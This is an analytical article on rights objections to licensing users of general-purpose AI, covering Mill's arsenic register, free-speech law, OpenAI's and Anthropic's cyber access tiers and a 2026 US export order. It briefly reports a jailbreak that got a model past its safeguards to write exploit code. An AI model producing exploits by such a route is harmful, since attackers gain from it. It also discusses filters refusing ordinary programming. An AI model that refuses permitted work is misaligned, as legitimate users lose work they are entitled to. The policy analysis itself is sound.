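# Rights-based objections to licensing users of general-purpose AI tools

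## What it means to license AI users, and what a rights objection claims

User licensing is any rule that makes a person meet a condition before using an artificial intelligence (AI) tool. The condition can be minor, such as giving a name, or demanding, such as proving a professional need to an official who is free to refuse. The dispute concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that serve many unrelated tasks, such as a chatbot that drafts letters and explains tax forms, or a coding agent that writes and runs software on its user's instructions. Governments and companies that favour such conditions mostly want to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, and in some cases to protect children. Opponents argue that using a general-purpose system is so close to speaking, reading or running one's own computer that nobody should need permission to do it.

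User licensing requires the customer to hold a licence. The word "licence" can also mean a government's approval of an AI developer, or a copyright holder's grant of rights in a piece of software.

### What a user may have to do

Under the lightest condition, the provider records each customer's identity and then serves everyone. This practice is familiar from financial regulation as the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces to the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. A stricter condition is proof of eligibility, which requires customers to show that they belong to an admitted group, usually defined by age or nationality. New Californian laws extend age checks to AI chatbots, as McConvey (2026) reported in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, and a US order of June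 2026 made nationality the test for access to two versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Proof of purpose or competence is a heavier condition still. The customer must explain what the tool is for, or show the training to handle it, and somebody must then judge the answer. Whether a reason is good enough is a matter of opinion, unlike an age shown on a passport. Monitoring is the heaviest condition because it has no end point. The provider watches how the customer uses the tool and can withdraw access at any time. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that apply once a model is in service, treats "explicit access-revocation procedures" as an ordinary part of access control, along with tiers that customers move up by meeting documented thresholds.

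This order holds for most people but not all. A dissident may find the identity record the worst of the four, and a fifteen-year-old can only wait out an age limit. The steps also merge in practice. The KYC scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would require cloud companies to verify their large customers, check the names against global watchlists, log all usage and refuse anyone unverified. It targets people who train very large models rather than people who chat with one, but it shows how easily an identity check can take on the other functions.

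An ordinary contract underlies all of this. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, and found that all six restrict inputs and outputs and make the user liable for both. Anyone can accept such terms with a click, so they seldom provoke a rights objection. They matter because a user who breaks them can lose the account.

A company or a state may impose any of these steps. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic acted on its own policy when it reserved the right to ask some users whose accounts it had flagged for a passport or driver's licence and a selfie. A state can also require companies to check their users. Texas, for example, requires pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The difference matters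 a great deal in law because constitutional rights mainly restrict governments. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits what a legislature may demand but leaves a private company largely free to choose its customers. The awkward cases are those where a company checks its users because it expects a government to order it to.

### Mill's register of poison buyers

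A permit system lets someone refuse an applicant, while a register only records who obtains a thing. Much of the argument over user licensing depends on this difference, and the best early account of it is by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's general principle was that society may coerce people only over conduct that damages the interests of others. The sale of poisons was a hard case for this principle because the same poison could be used to kill rats or to murder someone.

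Mill argued that when a government limits sales of a commodity to make it hard to get, it infringes the buyer's freedom rather than the seller's. He accepted that government may take precautions against crime as well as punish it afterwards, but he thought the preventive power "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty". Nearly every legitimate freedom makes some crime easier, he reasoned, so an official can almost always find a plausible reason to restrict it. That worry is especially strong for a general-purpose tool, which makes many things easier, including some crimes.

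Mill would have banned poisons if they were used only for murder, but they also had legitimate uses, and he saw that "restrictions cannot be imposed in the one case without operating in the other". Arsenic, for example, was what we now call dual use, meaning that it had both harmful and legitimate uses. In *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (1992), Bartrip describes how farmers in Victorian Britain dipped sheep and steeped grain in it, doctors prescribed it for fevers and skin disease, and manufacturers coloured wallpaper, toys and candles with it.

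Mill thought the state could require a warning label on poison, because no buyer can wish not to know that it is poisonous. But he thought it should not demand a doctor's certificate in all cases, since that would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. The objection is that the burden falls on people nobody suspects of anything. A farmer with rats, for example, would have to pay the fee, or go without poison if no doctor was available.

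Mill instead accepted a device he took from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The introduction to *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXXI* notes that Mill had edited Bentham's *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* as his first major work. Bentham called the device "preappointed evidence", meaning evidence that people create before any dispute exists, as they do when they sign a contract in front of witnesses. The seller of poison would write down "the exact time of the transaction, the name and address of the buyer", and the quality and quantity sold. The seller would also ask what the buyer wanted it for and record the answer, but would not have to judge it. A prescription made the purchase easier but was not required, though the law might require a third person to be present when the buyer had none.

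Mill thought such rules would be "no material impediment to obtaining the article", while anyone who misused it would run a serious risk of detection. The whole case for a register is that it deters misuse through the fear of being caught, which burdens the guilty, whereas a permit makes innocent people prove themselves first.

In the same chapter, Mill would let the law place a person convicted of violence while drunk under "a special legal restriction, personal to himself". This supports revoking a user's access after proven misuse, but gives little support for revoking it because a provider predicts misuse. Mill was more willing to license sellers than to obstruct buyers. He would allow only people of good reputation to sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would take away a publican's licence if the pub bred crime. But he rejected cutting the number of beer-houses to make alcohol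 harder to get, because that would inconvenience everyone on account of the few who would abuse easy access.

Parliament had already tried something close to his register. The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* obliged every seller to enter the buyer's name, address, occupation and stated purpose in a book, which both then signed, and set a penalty of up to £20 for false information. It went further than a register by limiting sales to adults and requiring a buyer who was a stranger to the shopkeeper to bring a witness known to them both. For a newcomer who knew nobody in the district, the witness rule would have worked as a permit that neighbours could withhold. The Act also anticipated what AI companies now call tiered access, where everyone gets a restricted version and some get more. Ordinary buyers received arsenic mixed with soot or indigo, so that it would show in food. Buyers who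 stated a purpose that the colouring would spoil could have it plain, in lots of at least ten pounds in weight.

Bartrip describes how hard campaigners pushed to turn the register into a permit. William Farr, the chief statistician of the General Register Office, wanted industrial poisons sold only to people with an employer's certificate. A *Times* editorial supported requiring a guarantee from someone such as a clergyman or doctor. The bill's sponsor, Lord Carlisle, wanted to restrict sales to men, but gave up the idea after what a contemporary source called "the indignant remonstrances of ladies". The organised doctors and pharmacists who lobbied for the Act also hoped it would help them win control of their own trades.

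The Act was a poor safeguard. The toxicologist Alfred Taylor testified in 1857 that he had never heard of a penalty under it, and some years later he called it "a dead letter". Grocers and village shopkeepers went on selling uncoloured arsenic on flimsy excuses. Bartrip concedes that no one can measure how many obeyed, but the failure he describes is one of enforcement, since a register offers no protection if sellers do not keep it.

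An AI provider has no such trouble, because its computers can log every request automatically. These logs are far better evidence than a grocer's book, but they are also far more intrusive. The arsenic book showed that a Mrs Smith bought two ounces for rats, but not what she did with them afterwards. A chatbot's logs can include a user's questions about illness, marriage or politics. Mill's approval of a register of purchases therefore does not extend to a register of everything a person does with the purchase.

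### Three versions of the objection

People who object to user licensing on rights grounds make at least three different claims, and they often run them together. One is that using AI is itself a protected activity, because asking a chatbot a question and reading the reply is a way of seeking and receiving information. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to do so in those words, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets the article, extends it to every form of idea that one person can transmit to another. It is unclear whether a machine's output counts. Recent American law helps the objectors up to a point. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that in *Chiles v. Salazar* the justices voted 8–1 that a counsellor's talk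 with a client is speech, even when sold as a service, and refused to treat it as professional conduct that a state may regulate more freely. But the speaker in that case was human. The claim is weaker still for a coding agent, because much of its output is action. It changes files, runs programs and may spend money.

Another claim can hold even if AI is no more speech than a printing press is. People increasingly write, study, organise and publish with AI's help, so a rule that takes it away damages those activities. The Human Rights Committee holds that Article 19 protects the means of expression as well as the expression, and counts electronic and internet-based modes among them. The strength of this claim depends on how much the activity suffers. A novelist who loses a chatbot still has a word processor, but a blind student whose only reader of scanned documents is an AI system loses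 much more. Because the claim can succeed for one person and fail for another under the same rule, it is a better argument for exemptions than for striking the rule down.

The most ambitious claim is that someone owes people access to AI tools. The general comment offers some support for this claim too, since the Committee wrote that states should take "all necessary steps" to foster the independence of new electronic media and to ensure individuals' access to them. But the Committee was writing in 2011 about networks through which people exchange ideas with one another, and it is debatable whether a chatbot is such a network.

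The last claim differs from the others because it asserts a positive right, a claim to be provided with something, rather than a negative right, a claim not to be interfered with. A negative right to use AI would forbid the state to interfere between a willing provider and a willing user, or to stop a person running an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download) at home. It would not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to open an account for anyone. A positive right would, or would at least oblige the state to ensure that some service was available. So the claims that courts accept most readily do not cover a company's own refusals, and the claim that would cover them is the hardest to enforce. The official explanations to *Article 52* of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights illustrate this difficulty of enforcement. Some Charter provisions are rights, while others are only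 "principles", which guide legislation but give nobody a direct claim to positive action. The Human Rights Committee partly addresses private refusals by holding that states must protect people against private acts that would impair free expression, in so far as the right can apply between private parties.

### When a burden is justified

Even if AI use is a protected right and an identity check burdens it, the check may still be lawful and morally right. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court accepted that adults have a right to see the material and that proving their age burdens that right, but held that they have no right to avoid the proof. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, a commentary by the American free-speech group FIRE, criticises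 the ruling as a break with earlier decisions. But even critics who think the Court weighed the burden badly must accept that it had to be weighed against the law's purpose. Mill held that "all restraint, quâ restraint, is an evil", yet he approved of several restraints. He also warned that although only harm to others can justify interference, it does not always do so.

American courts weigh rights against government interests at one of three levels of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target speech for what it communicates. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it uses the least restrictive means available. In *Chiles*, as SCOTUSblog reported, Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated that these laws are presumptively unconstitutional. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech only incidentally. They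 survive if they advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and do not burden "substantially more speech than necessary". Rational-basis review applies to laws that touch no protected speech or other fundamental right, and courts uphold them if any conceivable set of facts would give them a reasonable basis. The choice of level often decides the case. In the Texas litigation, the trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, the appeals court applied rational-basis review and let it stand, and the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it by six votes to three. A rule that requires permission before a person may speak also raises the problem of prior restraint, which American courts have long regarded with special suspicion.

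European and international bodies apply broadly the same test, known as proportionality, to every restriction on a right. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, a restriction must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect the rights of others. The Human Rights Committee applies a similar test to restrictions on expression, with a closed list of permitted aims that includes national security and public order. The Committee also places the burden of proof on the state and requires the law to be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. A restriction must also be the least intrusive way to provide the protection, so a permit requirement is hard to justify where a register would work as well. The older European Convention on Human Rights, which sets a minimum level of protection for the Charter, expressly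 lets states license broadcasters but has no similar clause for their audiences.

### Six questions for any licensing scheme

These tests are hard to apply in the abstract, because "licensing" covers everything from a signature in a shop to a security clearance. The result usually depends on the answers to six questions.

1. What does the licence cover? A rule for a whole chatbot touches every letter and every idle question that people bring to it. A rule for one ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, touches far less, much as Parliament regulated arsenic and left most other poisons alone.

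2. By what criterion does the licensor admit people? Age and nationality are easy to check and impossible to change by effort. Purpose and competence are closer to the actual danger, but somebody has to assess them.

3. How much discretion does the licensor have? The Human Rights Committee rules out any law that gives officials "unfettered discretion" to restrict expression. The shopkeeper of 1851 had a form to fill in.

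4. What records does the licensor keep, and who can read them? The Committee holds that people should be able to find out which public or private bodies hold files on them, and to have errors corrected.

5. What appeal does a refused person have? When public bodies turn down a request for information they hold, the Committee expects reasons and a route of appeal. Nothing in that passage covers a company that closes an account. Anthropic presents its identity check as part of an appeals process for flagged users, so the price of appealing may be the very disclosure that a user wished to avoid.

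6. What substitutes remain for the people whom the licensor refuses? If a refused user can turn to another good tool, the burden is lighter. The same substitute is open to anyone the rule was meant to stop: some observers of the Arsenic Act believed that it had merely led poisoners to choose a different poison.

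## Identity checks and access tiers run by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic already run permit systems for some of their users. Both apply them to computer security, where the dual-use problem that troubled Mill is especially severe. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, can repair it or exploit it, and the search is the same either way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the start of a repair or of an attack. A company often cannot tell which from the words alone. Both companies therefore make their ordinary models refuse much of this work, but allow more of it for people they have vetted.

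### Applying to OpenAI

An applicant may first hear of OpenAI's programme when a model refuses a request. If a user asks the default model for an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a known flaw), the model may instead offer a defensive tool, such as a scanner that checks the user's own software for the flaw. Or OpenAI may flag the chat as a possible security risk and point the user to the application form. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), the filters on OpenAI's commercial models block most cybersecurity prompts.

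OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the brand name Daybreak, with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals who want to join must have a paid plan and switch on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a credential that nobody can copy off it. A passkey saved on a phone does not meet this requirement. The rule protects vetted accounts from thieves, who would otherwise gain the extra abilities. According to OpenAI's current guidance, existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives a deadline one month earlier.

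The identity check begins only after that. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI uses an outside firm, Persona, to check government ID, carry out know-your-customer (KYC) screening and assess other "trust signals", such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI rejects anyone whose documents show them to be under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region.

Applicants may also have to describe their security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI then decides at its own discretion, weighing identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A well-known firm will pass that last test more easily than a hobbyist. No purchase or contract guarantees approval for the more specialised models. In a company, any employee can start an application, but an administrator must submit it. Public bodies have the easiest route,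 since OpenAI has promised Daybreak Blue to every verified government entity at half the commercial price.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The flagship, Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Daybreak Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model built for security work. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and accepts requests only from network addresses OpenAI has listed in advance. Some refusals remain at every level. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

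OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. Joining its access program does not change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data. Members must negotiate separately for "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store prompts and answers.

Members can lose approval if they turn off the security setting or no longer have a qualifying key on the account, though they keep their ordinary ChatGPT account. Correcting the fault does not restore approval, so they must repeat the identity check and reapply, with no guarantee of success. Anyone who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may permanently lose the whole account. Applicants who fail the identity check sometimes get another attempt, but OpenAI tells them that its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

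These rules had harsh results when OpenAI made the mistake. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed some Daybreak Blue users, apologised, and told them to reapply under current criteria. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described holding approval for more than a month, losing it because of the fault, and then failing the new check. Support staff called the result "definitive". This is one person's account, but OpenAI's published rules allow this outcome.

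### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic began with much narrower access. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced in April 2026, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release generally. Anthropic believed the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security professionals use Anthropic's less powerful models with fewer blocks.

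On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which now include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
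| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual submits a physical photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of the security work. An organisation adds its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also attest that they run background checks, and they must show a professional record. A testing firm can meet this last requirement with an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and either a redacted sample of recent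 work or a client reference. These requirements are more predictable than OpenAI's criteria, because applicants can see in advance what would count. They still do not create a fixed entitlement, as Anthropic warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval.

In an earlier October version of the same guide, Anthropic said it might turn away an organisation whose main business lay outside defence or whose work it could not confirm. The company also considers the legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel a member to hand over access, and it takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI, which states the same aim, by contrast has a standing promise to approve government bodies for its lower tier.

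Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so those for biology, for example, stay in place. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other uses in every tier. Members may work on their own systems or look for flaws independently, including for the rewards software makers pay for reporting them. They need further approval to do security work for clients.

Anthropic generally requires those who join the programme to accept data retention so that it can watch for misuse, and by default human reviewers may examine what the automated monitors flag. Organisations that already hold an exemption for certain models may use the programme without retention. Others may later qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as combining zero data retention with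 automated misuse monitoring. Eligible organisations will be able to keep the data in cloud storage that they control. Anthropic offers individuals no equivalent, so a lone researcher gives up more privacy than a bank does and receives a lower tier of access.

Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at any time in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant can still use the generally available models and can apply again after seven days.

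### Identity checks on flagged accounts

Anthropic's revised privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, also lets the company ask users to confirm their age or identity, separately from any check of professional standing. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change covers only consumer accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data can include a facial geometry template, a measured record of a person's face that may count as biometric information under state privacy laws.

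An Anthropic spokesperson said that the check would apply only to a small subset of flagged users, but the company's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, also allows for checks when users try to use certain capabilities or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". The spokesperson therefore described how Anthropic meant to use the checks in June 2026 rather than the limits on its power to require them.

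The check requires an original government-issued photo ID. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, student cards, mobile driving licences or temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting to replace a lost licence may have no acceptable ID. Persona collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance when it reviews an appeal, but says it does not copy them or train models on them. It may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. Users who fail the check can try several times and then write to Anthropic, and banned users can appeal through a form.

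A flagged user who cannot produce an identity document may lose access to the entire general-purpose tool, including every use that nobody considered dangerous, whereas a security researcher whom Anthropic turns down can still use Claude to draft letters or review code. Rights objections should therefore weigh more heavily against the identity check than against the security tiers, even though the check takes only a few minutes.

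### The case against private permits, and the companies' reply

Mill wanted the poison seller to record the buyer's purpose without judging it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both judge the applicant's purpose. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's plans with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations, and quoted the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin, who told reporters in April 2026 that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". Yet any scheme that weighs an applicant's usefulness to the wider security field also picks winners. Defenders of discretion argue that criminals can learn to satisfy a fixed checklist. That is a fair argument for having someone examine doubtful applications, but not for refusing applicants without giving reasons.

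Some exclusions of individuals are easier to defend than others. Anthropic lets a lone researcher check whether a security flaw is real but lets only organisations, which have staff, contracts and security controls that it can inspect, write attack tools. Barring people without acceptable ID is harder to defend, because lacking a passport is no sign of bad intentions and the rule most affects people who would struggle to get any document. OpenAI's limits by region and age similarly exclude people for facts they cannot quickly change.

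These schemes require users to accept monitoring. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French technology site LeMagIT, described the exchange as closer surveillance in return for Claude without its filters. Security staff lose more than personal privacy, because their conversations can amount to a list of their employer's unrepaired flaws. Passport scans stored alongside that list would also attract thieves. Still, logging is the part of these schemes that Mill's reasoning supports best. Anyone who accepts his register should focus any objection on how much data the companies keep and for how long.

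The appeal process is the weakest point. Both companies invite people to try again, which helps if the first photograph was blurred but does little for someone the company has misjudged, because the same company decides again. An independent reviewer would answer this objection without weakening the security check.

The companies reply that these tiers add to what people can do. Anthropic explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that defenders also need the most powerful tools. If the alternative is a block for everyone, a permit gives some people more access and takes none from the rest. The gains for defenders look large. Partners in Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its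 Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). That figure shows how useful the model was to the people Anthropic chose, but not whether the vetting kept attackers out.

The trouble with the reply is that the companies also decide how much to block. The security researcher Graham Helton ran into Anthropic's new safeguards in April 2026 after asking Claude for help with interesting patterns in the configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers record changes to their code. Helton (2026) reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude refused because the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Someone in that position who applies for verification hands over a passport to get past a filter's mistake. Anthropic acknowledges false positives and says it is working to reduce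 them. Its argument is persuasive for writing exploits, where a general release could do real harm, but weak for ordinary programming that the filter catches by accident.

### Why the Constitution does not reach a company's refusal

An applicant refused under OpenAI's own rules cannot ask a court to test those rules against the First Amendment, as they could if Congress had enacted them. The First Amendment restricts Congress, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that restriction to the states, so courts apply them only to "state action", meaning conduct for which a government is responsible. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a private operator of public-access television channels in New York, because hosting other people's speech is not a function that only governments have traditionally performed.

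One reason for the rule is that a state can fine or imprison people who disobey it, whereas a company can only withhold its own service. The other is that companies have freedoms too. A court that forced Anthropic to write exploits for every customer would restrict Anthropic's choice of what to make and whom to serve. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as the platform's own expression. An AI company might claim similar protection for its decisions about what a model will produce, but that claim is contestable.

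Critics can reply that a private refusal hurts as much as a public one when only a few companies offer the strongest models and they ask for similar documents. This reply is weaker if people can get comparable models elsewhere, and OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many capable models would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight. Even if the critics are right about these companies' power, the remedy would lie with legislatures, which could require reasons for a refusal and an outside appeal. The UN Human Rights Committee's view that states must protect expression against some private interference gives legislatures grounds for such a law.

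### When government pressure changes the answer

A company's refusal becomes a constitutional matter if the government is behind it. The clearest case is a direct command, such as the June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Claude models. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government had agreed to lift the order by 1 July. Informal pressure is harder to classify, and the leading decision on it is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

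The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's financial regulator, alleging that she pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that her department would be less interested in pursuing certain violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge businesses to avoid it, but they may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress views they dislike.

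Courts ask whether the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The claim is against the official, and the insurers that gave in to Vullo did not become state actors by doing so.

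An AI user could use this reasoning if, for example, a regulator threatened OpenAI with an investigation unless it closed the account of a journalist whose articles annoyed the government. Most refusals in the security programmes are different, because a request to keep exploit-writing away from unvetted strangers is aimed at a dangerous ability, and a court might see no attempt to suppress anyone's views. The user would also have to show that the pressure caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, social media users and two states failed to establish their right to sue because they could not sufficiently link the platforms' restrictions to the officials who had urged them. Both AI companies have their own commercial and safety reasons to vet customers, which makes the link harder to prove. SC Media noted that Anthropic's identity policy arrived amid disagreements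 with the Trump administration, but those disagreements are not evidence of a threat.

Anthropic's top tier comes closest of these programmes to state action, because the US government takes part in reviewing every new applicant. *Vullo* does not settle whether the state is responsible for the resulting decisions, because cooperation is different from coercion. Under an older decision, *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the state is responsible for a private decision when it has used coercive power or given such significant encouragement that the law treats the decision as the state's own. The answer would depend largely on whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. The question does not arise for existing Glasswing members using current models, since Anthropic moved them into the tier without a fresh approval. A new applicant whom the government had effectively vetoed would have a stronger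 argument that the state was responsible, but would still need to persuade a court that testing a power grid with an AI model is speech.

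## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from foreign nationals, and within hours nobody could use either of them. Because the order came from the state, the rights objections that fail against a company's own rules apply to it directly.

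### Eighteen days in June

The order was a private letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

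Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer because, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them.

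The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, given by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and it refused. An official told Axios that the administration had also tried to get the release paused (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it, in a story carried by teiss as *US saw risk of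 Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption covered the partners' foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Newsday reported that Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations the government had approved.

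Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter that inspects requests, which blocked the technique found by Amazon more than 99% of the time. It also promised government testers more access to powerful models before release. The new filter stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement burdens every user of Fable 5.

### The legal theory

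The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and normally publishes a list of the items they control. The Biden administration added model weights, a model's trained parameters, to that list, but the Trump administration abandoned the change in May 2025, which left no entry covering Claude.

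Lutnick therefore used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors to China, usually about specific customers. No previous letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

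He cited section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

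The part of the theory that treats a conversation with Claude in Texas as an export rests on the deemed-export rule, not on either provision. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a factory that shows controlled blueprints to a visiting Indian engineer has, in law, exported them to India. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an employee with a green card could use Fable 5 under the order while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

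### Does answering a prompt release the model?

The theory works only if Anthropic "releases" technology when Claude answers a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. Weights fit the rule best, because anybody who has them can run the model. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign staff, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak.

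Controls on a model's outputs would affect ordinary users. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some model outputs, such as material that would enable a cyberattack. Partly for this reason, he called the legal framework "facially plausible". In reply, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any outputs, or any controlled items that those outputs would help to make. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer Claude has not yet written is at most potential access.

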